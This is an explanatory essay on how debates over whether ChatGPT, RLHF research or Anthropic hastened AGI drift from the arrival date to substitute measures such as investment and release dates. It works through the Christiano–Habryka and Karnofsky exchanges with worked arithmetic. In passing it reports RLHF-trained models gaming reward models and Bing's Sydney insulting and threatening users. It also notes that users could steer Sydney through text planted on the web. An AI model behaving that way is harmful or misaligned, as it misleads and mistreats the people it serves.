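# Moving goalposts in debates about whether a development brought artificial general intelligence closer

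## What it means to say that a development shortened the time to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. People often claim that a particular model, technique, company or discovery brought it closer. Examples include OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, the founding of its rival Anthropic and, lately, the use of AI in AI research. These claims are about when AGI will arrive. Evidence about that is hard to find, so people who argue over the claims tend to turn to things that are easier to measure, such as investment, models' test scores or programmers' output. Critics call this moving the goalposts. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the original claim was about.

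### AGI and its arrival date

The definition just given is broad and has many rivals. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote this wording as one of many that mainly suit the organisations trying to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects his definition, along with several others, partly on the ground that a definition must be measurable.

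*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to meet that complaint. It requires an AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it tests for this by adapting the test batteries that psychologists use on people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 fall short of that standard because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and they do very well on knowledge but badly on long-term memory storage. The definition still does not settle whether a system qualifies if it performs only when a person prompts it.

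The *arrival date* is the date on which AGI, under a stated definition, first exists. The choice of definition can move it by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, cites a survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put such machines to use.

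People also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, found that neither man had given a definition or a test, and added that no generally accepted test exists. Others put the date earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came when machines began to have language; he and Peter Norvig had announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. But Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI long before the companies adopted the term, finds that Astra lacks a creative spark.

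If AGI arrived by 2023, nothing released in 2025 can have shortened the time to it. Two people may agree on everything a development did and still disagree on whether it brought AGI closer, because they count different events as the arrival of AGI.

### A difference between two dates

To say that a development shortened the time to AGI is to compare the actual world with another world that lacks the development. That other world is the *baseline*, and a speaker has to describe it closely enough for the comparison to make sense. The *acceleration effect* is then a subtraction:

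acceleration effect = arrival date in the baseline − actual arrival date

A positive result means that the development brought AGI closer. A negative one means that it caused a delay.

Statisticians have a general theory of such subtractions. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a cause on a given unit (a pupil, a household, a plot of land) as the outcome under that cause minus the outcome the same unit would have had under another. An effect is therefore always relative to some alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Imbens and Rubin, in *Causality*, put the point in terms of time. Before the treatment is applied, either outcome could still be observed, but afterwards at most one can be. Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient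 called Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one with a new kind of surgery. Choosing the surgery would therefore shorten her life by three years. If she takes the standard treatment, her doctors will never learn how long she would have lived after the surgery.

Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. A scientist may assume that a piece of equipment behaves today as it did yesterday, measure it under one condition and then the other, and subtract. Or she may give up on the single case and compare averages over many, treating some patients one way and some the other. Averages help little with AGI because it arrives for the first time only once, and nobody can rerun the years before it. People can therefore only argue about how the baseline would have gone. This is a weak position, but Holland said that the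 problem does not rule out all relevant knowledge. For example, an observer who knows that three rivals were within months of releasing the same product knows something about the baseline.

Suppose a company releases a model and AGI arrives in 2032, but without the release it would have arrived in 2033. The acceleration effect is one year. In a real dispute, people could observe only the first date. They would have to argue for the second, which is the baseline that determines the size of the effect.

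A critic of the company might say that the release was a small part of what it did, because it also trained researchers, published its methods and pushed its competitors to spend more. The critic's baseline is a world in which the company never existed. If AGI arrives in 2036 in that world, the effect is 2036 − 2032, or four years. The sentence "the company shortened the time to AGI by more than a year" is then true against this baseline but false against the first, although the facts about the actual world are the same.

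Even "the company never existed" leaves open what its founders would have done instead. If they had gone into unrelated work, 2036 may be the right estimate. If they had stayed together at a larger firm and built much the same models there, AGI might have come in 2032 anyway, in which case the company had no effect on the date.

Epidemiologists have faced the same problem with body weight. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that studies of obesity and mortality do not state which interventions on body weight they compare. People can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, and the effect on their lifespan may differ, so the question as it stands has no single answer. Other epidemiologists find this too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* includes the objection that, under such a rule, conditions like obesity and high blood pressure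 would no longer count as causes, although the field has studied them successfully. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it also applies to AGI. Nobody can describe a world without a certain company in every detail, so a rule that required this would exclude every claim that a development shortened the time to AGI. But the description still has to be detailed enough that two people who accept it will not reach estimates as different as one year and four years for the time saved.

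### Two readings of "it shortened timelines"

In discussions of AI the word "timelines" commonly means forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and Sarma and colleagues use it in that way. So when somebody says that a release shortened timelines, the remark has two readings. One is "AGI will come sooner because of this release". The other is "I now expect AGI sooner than I did". The first asserts an acceleration effect. The second reports a *forecast update*, a change in someone's belief about the arrival date, which can also be written as a subtraction:

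forecast update = date expected before the news − date expected after it

The acceleration effect compares the dates of AGI in two worlds, while the forecast update compares two beliefs about the date in one world. The two can differ greatly. In the invented example, an observer might have expected AGI in 2040 before the release and in 2034 after it, a change of six years, even though the release brought AGI forward by only one. The other five years of her update come from learning that the field was already further along than she had thought, and it would have been just as far along if the company had kept the model to itself. A laboratory could also make a discovery that brings AGI forward and tell no one, in which case no outsider's forecast would change.

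In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was thirteen years earlier than in a survey only a year before. The forecast for the full automation of labour moved forward by forty-eight years, from 2164 to 2116. The respondents had changed their minds, perhaps with good reason, but it would be odd to conclude that one year's events had brought the milestones themselves forward by that much. Asking about the same milestone in different words can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

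Forecast updates can still be useful evidence. A forecaster may have moved her date because she thinks the release will speed up later work, in which case her update includes an opinion about the acceleration effect. But the size of the update does not show whether it includes such an opinion, so she has to say that it does and how much of the change it accounts for.

### What takes the place of the date

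A *substitute quantity* is anything other than the arrival date that takes its place in an argument. Forecasts are one such quantity, and disputes about acceleration have brought in a number of others:

- investment, the money that goes into AI after the development;
- release dates, the dates on which companies make particular models available;
- preparation time, which runs from the point when useful safety work becomes possible to the arrival date;
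- takeoff speed, or how fast capabilities rise around and after the arrival of AGI (it may depend on a *hardware overhang*, computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for AI, which lets later progress come in a burst);
- forecasts, the dates at which people expect AGI;
- benchmark trends, the pace at which models improve on standard tests, including tests of their *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate;
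- programmer output, and with it *uplift*, or how many times faster people work with AI than without it on a stated kind of work.

Any of these may affect when AGI arrives. Extra money could bring it sooner, but showing that it will takes a further argument, and the substitution hides the need for one. Logicians call the general mistake *ignoratio elenchi*, or irrelevant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example in which someone claims that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada, and an opponent offers a sound proof that it is not the biggest, which does not refute the claim.

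A related mistake is to credit a release with speeding up AI progress just because the speedup came after it. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a government that abolishes a petrol tax in spring and takes credit when unemployment falls in autumn, though new machinery or foreign demand may have caused the fall. A graph that steepens after a certain month has the same weakness, because it has no baseline to show what would have happened without the release.

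### Moving the goalposts and revising openly

To *move the goalposts* is to change the criterion for judging a claim once there is evidence bearing on it, without saying how the original claim held up. In the standard example, a doubter asks for proof, receives it, and asks for more. A claimant can also move the goalposts by replacing a claim that is in difficulty with one that is easier to defend. For example, someone might start by saying "this release brought AGI closer" and end by saying "it brought in a lot of money" without addressing the first claim.

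Three named fallacies are related to moving the goalposts. *Equivocation* uses a word in two senses as if they were one, as in the argument that everyone's timelines shortened after a release, so the release shortened the timeline. The premise is about forecasts, but the conclusion is about when AGI will arrive. In a *motte-and-bailey*, the speaker treats a bold claim and a similar but more modest one as the same. (In a medieval castle, the bailey was the land inside the outer barrier, and the motte was the tower to which defenders withdrew under attack.) For example, a speaker asserts that a company brought AGI closer, retreats under criticism to the claim that it attracted attention to the field, and returns to the bold claim once the critic has left. The return distinguishes this from an ordinary retreat. *No true Scotsman* protects a generalisation by defining counterexamples away, as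 when someone says that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, on hearing of one who did, replies that he was no true Scotsman. Someone who says that only general intelligence could pass a certain exam, then dismisses a machine's pass as "not real intelligence", commits the same fallacy if "real" serves only to exclude the machine.

These charges require care about who said what. If one commentator claims that a release brought AGI closer and another claims only that it raised investment, neither has retreated from a claim. If the two belong to the same camp, a critic may fairly ask which claim the camp stands behind, but the difference between their claims doesn't show that either commentator was being evasive.

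People can have honest reasons for changing their criterion. The first one may have been a poor proxy for what they cared about, and sometimes they can discover this only when a machine meets it. Chess is the standard example. *The AI Progress Paradox* recounts that in the early days of computing, people assumed a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only chess players they knew of were humans, who could also think about everything else. Programmers then wrote decent chess programs using methods that had very little to do with general intelligence. Those who then stopped treating chess as a sign of AGI had learned that playing it doesn't require general intelligence, and it would have been unreasonable to keep the old test just for consistency.

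The same can happen with a claim about acceleration. Suppose a researcher says that a release brought AGI closer and regards this as bad news. Under questioning, she realises that her main worry has always been whether people who work on safety will have enough time with systems worth studying. Preparation time measures that concern better than the arrival date does, so she is right to adopt it. She makes an *open revision* if she announces the change, gives this reason for it, and states how the first claim fared, even if she can report only that she has no evidence that the date moved. If she leaves that last part out, her listeners may go on believing the original claim because of evidence for a different one. She can move the goalposts this way in good faith if she has forgotten what she first claimed.

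People on both sides of the argument over whether AGI is already here accuse each other of moving the goalposts. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between machine and human after each advance to keep the two apart, and that the leading laboratories now try to erase it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that recent announcements of AGI depend on a weakened definition, which replaces flexible competence in unfamiliar situations with high benchmark scores or economically useful work. Their history is open to challenge because many definitions have been in circulation, but they make the right kind of complaint by naming the old and new criteria and asking what happened to the old one. Readers can hold Marcus to a stated criterion too, because he and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and specified that success on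 at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

A dispute about acceleration can be put to the same kind of check with three questions:

1. What was first claimed?
2. Which quantity was the evidence about?
3. Was the first claim conceded, scored or dropped?

Suppose a speaker claims that a release brought AGI a year closer, a critic asks for evidence, and the speaker produces figures showing that investment in AI doubled in the following year. The claim was about the arrival date, relative to a baseline the speaker has yet to describe, but the evidence is about investment. Whether the claim is conceded, scored or dropped depends on what happens next. If the speaker admits that the figures don't show that the release brought AGI a year closer, she has conceded the claim, at least for now. If anyone explains what the doubling implies for the arrival date and gives a verdict, even that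 nobody can yet tell, the claim has been scored. If the two go on to argue about whether investment really doubled, they have dropped the claim, however good the figures are.

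## ChatGPT and learning from human feedback: from the date of AGI to the amount of investment

An argument from early 2023 resembles the invented example of the speaker with her investment figures, except that here both sides went on to estimate the investment's effect on the date of AGI in weeks. That January, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published an essay defending research he had done at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He and his colleagues had developed a way of training language models on people's judgements of their output, which OpenAI later used in ChatGPT. Christiano's aim had been to make AI safer. Some people with the same aim thought the work had done more harm than good, because it made AI systems more useful and profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous ones. Christiano answered this and several other objections in his essay. Oliver Habryka,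 who runs an online forum where AI safety researchers post their work, commented that he found the answer to this one baffling.

Neither of them defined AGI, and they used "powerful AI", "dangerous capabilities" and "AGI timelines" almost interchangeably. This matters less here than it would in a forecast, because if extra money moves all AI research forward by two weeks, every later milestone comes about two weeks sooner, whichever one is called AGI.

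### How the training method works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has been trained to predict text, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers have the model write several responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model until its responses score higher. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* calls this the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models. The reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), calls the reward model "just a vibe check" because it learns what human raters tend to like. A language model trained against it for too long learns to produce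 responses that score well without being good.

The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to imitate them. Much of the argument between Christiano and Habryka was about how much OpenAI could have achieved with this simpler method.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT work?

Habryka held that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose successors ChatGPT was built on, and that most of ChatGPT's success was therefore due to RLHF. He added that no other laboratory working on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between the two releases, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He put that interval at a year and a half, but GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so it was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument. He said he had been telling people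 for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and that they had replied that if so, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it.

Signs of commercial value appeared before ChatGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a comment on the model in which OpenAI first brought this line of research together, notes that a version with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion, and concludes that people interested purely in capabilities should take notice. But it also lists separating the effect of the learning algorithm from the effect of the human preference data as work still to do, and Christiano and Habryka disagreed about this question.

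Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly with ordinary users, when earlier models were meant for developers, and making it easy to try. He also thought it succeeded because the public had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, so a convenient demonstration shocked people, and because the underlying model had improved for reasons that had little to do with RLHF. Another commenter agreed, noting that OpenAI had already offered developers a similar instruction-following model, which had not become popular.

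Christiano cited two OpenAI models as evidence. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. But human feedback had also shaped text-davinci-002, because OpenAI had trained it to imitate those of its outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Some people use the term RLHF broadly enough to cover this method. The two models may also have learned from different data to begin with. At best, then, the comparison measures what the reinforcement learning step adds once a company already has human ratings. It is weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had done the early research on human feedback.

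Habryka replied that supervised data would have taken much more work to produce and would have given OpenAI less control, especially over offensive or controversial remarks, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano blamed the earlier chatbots' failures on weaker underlying models. A third commenter suggested that the two methods might differ modestly in how often they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well it avoids bad answers. If so, head-to-head comparisons on ordinary tasks could be accurate and still miss most of the commercial value of RLHF.

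They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano said RLHF was inevitable, and that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at it or something equally good. Habryka did not consider Schulman an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial use. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano's circle had not influenced.

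Even on Christiano's account, the research had some effect on the date of AGI, because doing inevitable work earlier brings its results forward. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed "wildly" that his part in RLHF and early language model training had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had cut the time to powerful AI by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days. He gave no figure for RLHF alone. The research could also have affected the date by a route other than ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has said that OpenAI scaled up its language models because the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF to work on. If that was an important motive, RLHF research may have encouraged OpenAI to build larger models years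 before it improved any product.

### Ten billion dollars of what?

In his first comment, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano thought this far too high. In his view, ChatGPT had exposed a gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do, but that gap would have closed soon anyway, probably with the release of GPT-4. So he took as the baseline a world in which investors recognized the models' abilities a little later. He thought it better to measure how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long, than to estimate a lump sum. He also suspected double counting, since OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips, GPT-3 and a number of other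 products had all affected investment. If each received credit on the scale Habryka proposed, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained.

He then asked Habryka how much money he thought was going into AI in 2023. Habryka estimated $200 billion to $500 billion, most of it inside large companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about 50% from year to year and that products like ChatGPT accounted for half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which Habryka thought was reasonable for the most successful AI product of recent years.

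This cleared up much of the disagreement. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. Ten billion dollars out of $200 billion to $500 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and he was "probably happy to agree" to that. He also corrected a statistical point in Habryka's favour, which made his own complaint about double counting weaker than he had made it sound. The variances of independent influences add, so if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent influences of $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100².

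There are two reasons to be cautious about the agreement. First, Habryka began with investment in capabilities research, but his later total covered nearly all corporate spending on AI, including products that do nothing to advance research. It isn't obvious that a dollar of each should count equally. Second, the total was a guess, and another commenter thought it was too high. He calculated that $50 billion at each of four large companies would pay for about 55,000 staff per company, when each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. He would have expected about $50 billion from the major companies combined. If the $10 billion figure is right, a smaller total makes ChatGPT matter more, since $10 billion is 20% of $50 billion.

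### From dollars to weeks

To get from money to the arrival date one needs to know how fast investment was growing anyway. Suppose it grows at a steady rate. A lasting increase of a few percent then puts the field where it would otherwise have been a few weeks later, and the gain is

weeks gained = 52 × ln(1 + increase) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If investment doubles every year, a 2% increase brings AGI about one and a half weeks closer, and a 5% increase a little under four. If investment grows by half each year, the same increases bring it about two and a half and six weeks closer. The growth rates are invented, and the formula is an illustration, not Christiano's own. These figures assume that the date of AGI depends only on money. It also depends on skilled people and ideas, which do not automatically come sooner when the money does, so the true gain should be smaller.

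Christiano thought that a 2% to 5% increase in investment could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, depending on the growth of investment, how much that growth causes further growth, diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people. If the increase lasted only a year, he expected less than a week. Habryka had calculated his $10 billion as a share of one year's investment, so the lower estimate might apply unless the extra investment continued. Christiano also estimated ChatGPT's total effect, through investment or otherwise. He thought AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released it.

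Habryka did not think the new money was average money. Much of it would go to organisations that were trying to build AGI, and he guessed that it would do three to five times as much to hasten AGI as other AI investment. Applying his weight to Christiano's conversion gives (arithmetic):

- at the low end, 1 week × 3 = 3 weeks;
- at the high end, 2 weeks × 5 = 10 weeks.

His own total was even higher, at 8 to 16 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and he expected the first extra billions in investment to attract more.

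Once Christiano and Habryka used "AI investment" to mean the same thing, they agreed about the money but still differed about the date. Christiano's range ended at four weeks and Habryka's began at eight. The midpoint of Habryka's range, 12 weeks, is almost five times the midpoint of Christiano's, 2.5 weeks. Habryka thought the estimates were "not enormously far" apart, and both were indeed small, at weeks or a few months, compared with forecasts that run to years or decades. Settling whether $10 billion was a sensible figure left most of the difference in place, even though the dispute had seemed to be about that figure. The remaining difference came from their views on how much each dollar matters and on the unlikely cases in which ChatGPT changed the race altogether. Neither man offered evidence on those points beyond his own judgement.

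GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have drawn investors' attention just as well, ChatGPT drew it at most fifteen weeks earlier. Habryka's upper figure would then be slightly too high even if AGI also arrived fifteen weeks earlier as a result. The dispute over Anthropic is mainly about whether an earlier release does make AGI arrive earlier.

These estimates are about the release of ChatGPT, but the essay was about research on RLHF. Estimating the effect of the research means multiplying them by the share of ChatGPT's effect that was due to RLHF. Habryka put that share at half or more, which works out to at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought supervised training would have done about as well, which implies a share close to zero. They therefore disagreed more about the original question, the effect of the research, than about the one they ended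 up answering. Even Habryka's figure assumes that nobody else would have developed RLHF in time for ChatGPT.

Right after giving his estimate in weeks, Christiano changed the subject by asking whether the more important effect was that more people would enter the field. Habryka agreed that, apart from shorter timelines, the number of competitors worried him most. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and expected regulation to be harder to pass once both had committed to AI. Another commenter thought it might become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow and because the public had begun to worry. If he was right, part of ChatGPT's effect could even be to delay AGI. Neither Christiano nor Habryka used the new topic to avoid the question of timing, since the discussion already included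 estimates in weeks.

### Sydney and a hundred million users

Two pieces of evidence arrived within weeks, and Habryka brought both into the discussion. The first was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, soon became notorious for insulting and threatening people. Relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had built it, Habryka thought Sydney had been made with the next best method after RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and inferred that RLHF had made the difference in whether a company could sell a chatbot. He also predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney, and offered a bet on what would happen if the company relied on supervised training instead.

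The inference depends on the guess, and even if the guess was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. One commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself a great deal and two earlier models without RLHF, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not. Another pointed out that Sydney read search results, so users could steer it by planting text on the web, which nobody could do to ChatGPT. He agreed with Habryka that average scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to how a product will hold up against hostile users. Sydney is thus some evidence that RLHF was worth a good deal to companies, and some evidence against Christiano's view that supervised training would have served nearly as well. To estimate the effect on the date of AGI, one would still need to know how much investment RLHF attracted, what share of it would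 not have come anyway, and by how many weeks that share moved the date.

The second piece of evidence was the number of users. On 1 February 2023 Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, faster than any consumer application before it. About 13 million people a day were visiting the site, more than twice as many as in December. Habryka had not expected growth on that scale, and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. He did not say whether he was raising the estimate in dollars, which would become $15 billion, or the one in weeks, which would become 12 to 24 weeks.

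A record number of users is a reason to expect more investment, so it was fair to revise the dollar figure. It is a weaker reason to revise the number of weeks, because the two men still disagreed about how much a dollar of investment hastens AGI, and the number of users is not evidence of that. It also does not help to decide between their explanations of ChatGPT's success. Christiano attributed the success to a free and convenient interface to a model that most people had never tried, which would also attract users quickly.

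### What later spending can show

Companies spent far more on AI in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, which fits both Habryka's view and Christiano's. Christiano had said that the investment would have come anyway, a little later. On his account, spending in 2026 should be enormous with or without ChatGPT, and its release should have made a difference mainly in the first months. The increase does count against anyone who expected the enthusiasm of early 2023 to fade without lasting investment, but Christiano had not said that it would.

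More useful evidence would come from the months around the release. Researchers could compare company budgets drawn up before November 2022 with what the same companies spent in 2023, and internal plans might show whether and when Google meant to release its own chatbot. These records could support an estimate in Christiano's unit, a number of dollars brought forward by a number of months. Habryka's weight of three to five depends on where the new money went, so researchers would then have to separate spending on research from spending on serving customers, which large totals for data centres do not do.

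### What became of the first claim

Christiano set out to answer the claim that research on RLHF had hastened the arrival of dangerous AI. The evidence concerned a comparison of two OpenAI models, the likely size of AI investment, a badly behaved chatbot and a count of users, none of which measured the arrival date.

Yet accusing either man of moving the goalposts would be unfair. Habryka named investment in his first comment, as a step on the way to the date of AGI, and he gave an estimate in weeks when Christiano asked for one. Christiano said what he accepted about the investment before he raised the question of new competitors. Both thought that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer, by one to four weeks in one estimate and by 8 to 16 weeks in the other. These numbers are guesses, but they estimate the right quantity against a baseline that a reader can identify.

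The two never agreed on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, or how much later others would have developed RLHF. Once they turned to the total for ChatGPT, they gave no joint verdict on the RLHF research, and they seem to have dropped that part of the claim by accident. The estimates in the exchange, one to four weeks and 8 to 16 weeks, were for a different event, so these figures don't show how much closer RLHF brought AGI.

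## Anthropic and the race: from release dates to the date of AGI

The dispute over ChatGPT did not settle whether releasing a product earlier makes AGI arrive earlier. Holden Karnofsky and a commenter argued over that question in 2023, using the AI company Anthropic as their example. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic to do safety research on advanced models, which required building them. Karnofsky had published a playbook for reducing the risks of AI, which proposed, among other things, that a careful company compete at the front of the field. He had a conflict of interest, since his wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders. He later joined the company himself.

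The commenter objected that such a company makes the leader "feel the heat" and so develop its models faster and release them less carefully. Karnofsky agreed that this happens but thought the effect was small in a field with many players, and asked for a number. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened "timelines" by 3 to 5 months over the previous nine months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. The two were discussing *transformative AI*, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a different milestone from AGI, but their arguments apply to both.

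### From an earlier product to an earlier AGI

The commenter's estimate has two steps, the first of which is that Anthropic causes OpenAI to release its products earlier. The commenter argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer to improve on ChatGPT, and then on a GPT-4 without plugins or a tool for running code, because no other company had released anything comparable and Google had not competed seriously for seven months. This is plausible for the middle of 2023, when Anthropic had just released a model that could take in very long documents and OpenAI needed to respond. The argument is weaker for the release of ChatGPT itself. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but was still keeping it for research when ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI would have been reacting to a product that a rival might release. The commenter offered no evidence from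 inside OpenAI that it was reacting to that possibility.

Karnofsky mostly disputed the second step, from earlier products to earlier transformative AI. He called it "a big leap" to assume that releasing a product some months earlier brings transformative AI forward by the same number of months, and thought the history of other technologies made this fairly clear. The commenter agreed that it was a leap, but argued that the release gap was a lower bound on how much sooner transformative AI would arrive, because an earlier release also brings investment, demand for chips and talented people into the field earlier, and because better AI speeds up work on AI. The commenter added that ChatGPT, unlike most products, had changed the whole industry.

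Karnofsky replied that estimates of the effect of ChatGPT's release should hold GPT-4's release date fixed. OpenAI would have continued training and research in the meantime. The companies that mattered most were already active before ChatGPT and had enough money to work at close to full speed for the few months until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would then have been just as impressive and earned as much, and other products, such as the image generator Midjourney, were also attracting investors.

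Karnofsky described two simple models of how investors behave. In one, ChatGPT creates so much excitement that money and people enter the field as fast as time allows, so releasing it three months later delays everything that follows. In the other, investment depends on the best AI that people can see, so the timing of ChatGPT would hardly have mattered, because GPT-4 would have drawn the same investment on the same date. Karnofsky guessed that the truth lay in between. He added that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed policymakers' attention, so anyone who expects regulation to slow AI down should subtract something from their estimate of the acceleration.

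Holding GPT-4's release date fixed is right for the question Karnofsky was answering, but the commenter had asked a different one. The original estimate was about the effect of Anthropic's existence, and the commenter was comparing against a world without Anthropic, where GPT-4 comes out later too. Karnofsky's argument about ChatGPT therefore does not refute the whole estimate, provided that Anthropic did hasten GPT-4.

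His last objection applies to both baselines. More investment, more talent and more impressive demonstrations would almost inevitably have come before transformative AI anyway. He could not see how a release that brought all of them forward by three months could bring transformative AI forward by more than that.

### When a head start lasts

Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already published an argument for the opposite view. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) was partly a reply to Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback, in particular to his point that other people would soon have done the same. It includes a hypothetical graph in which capabilities grow exponentially, and a small early improvement lifts the curve so that it reaches the level of dangerous AI much sooner.

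Readers pointed out that the graph showed a large improvement. The lifted curve was about twice as high as the original, so the field had gained a doubling at once. One reader wrote that if a jump brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, it was worth five years of progress. The formula used in the ChatGPT dispute to convert extra investment into weeks also works for capabilities. If their level *C* grows exponentially (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*) and somebody raises it by a fraction *j*, every later milestone comes sooner by ln(1 + *j*) ÷ *k*, which is the time the field would otherwise have needed to make the same gain. The two curves stay the same amount of time apart even as the gap in capabilities between them widens.

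Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration of compounding, and gave the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of extra investment now. If that investment grows at 20% a year, it adds far more than $2 billion after ten years. This is true, but it doesn't show that the time saved grows. Suppose total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows at 20% a year. The extra $2 billion puts the field about 40 days ahead. Ten years later, the $2 billion has become $12.4 billion and the total $619 billion, so the addition is still 2% and the field is still about 40 days ahead.

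One reader wondered whether Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were faster than exponential. In such a model, an early improvement of 2% does save more time than a late one, because the field moves slowly at first and would have taken longer to make it. But as long as the pace of progress depends only on the current level of capabilities, a jump to the level the field would have reached in three months brings every later level forward by only three months, however steep the curve becomes.

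The head start shrinks if progress also depends on things that arrive on a separate schedule. A company that finishes a model early may still have to wait for the same new chips or data centre. The head start grows only if the field keeps moving faster than it would have at the same level of capabilities in the baseline. A new competitor could make it grow by causing every other company to spend more for years.

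Conjecture made a better argument in the same essay, that years can pass before somebody else makes the same discovery. Chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) was known for a few years only to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models. Once it became public, the laboratories began to train models to reason this way. If obvious-looking ideas can stay unused for years, "others would soon have done it" is a risky assumption, and the head start may be much longer than three months. A critic asked why Conjecture thought that this delay had slowed progress "drastically". The question is reasonable, since the models of that time may have been too weak to gain much from the technique.

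### An example with numbers

Suppose that a release causes spending on AI to rise by 20%, and that without the release the same rise would have come three months later. Suppose also that progress grows with the square root of spending, because extra money has diminishing returns. For 91 days the field then works √1.2 ≈ 1.095 times as fast as in the baseline, and gets through nearly nine extra days' worth of work at the old pace. After that, spending is the same in both worlds and both move at the faster pace, at which the baseline world needs eight days to catch up. In general,

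days gained = days brought forward × (1 − 1 ÷ *r*)

where *r* is how many times faster the field works after the rise. Here that is 91 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.095), or about eight days. The release brought the money forward by three months and AGI by little more than a week.

Diminishing returns explain only part of the difference. If progress were proportional to spending, so that *r* was 1.2, the gain would still be only about 15 days. A gain of the full three months would require an infinite *r*, meaning the field made no progress until the extra money came. This is roughly the case in which every later step has to wait for the release. It could be true of a discovery that nobody can work without, but it is hard to believe of ChatGPT, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out.

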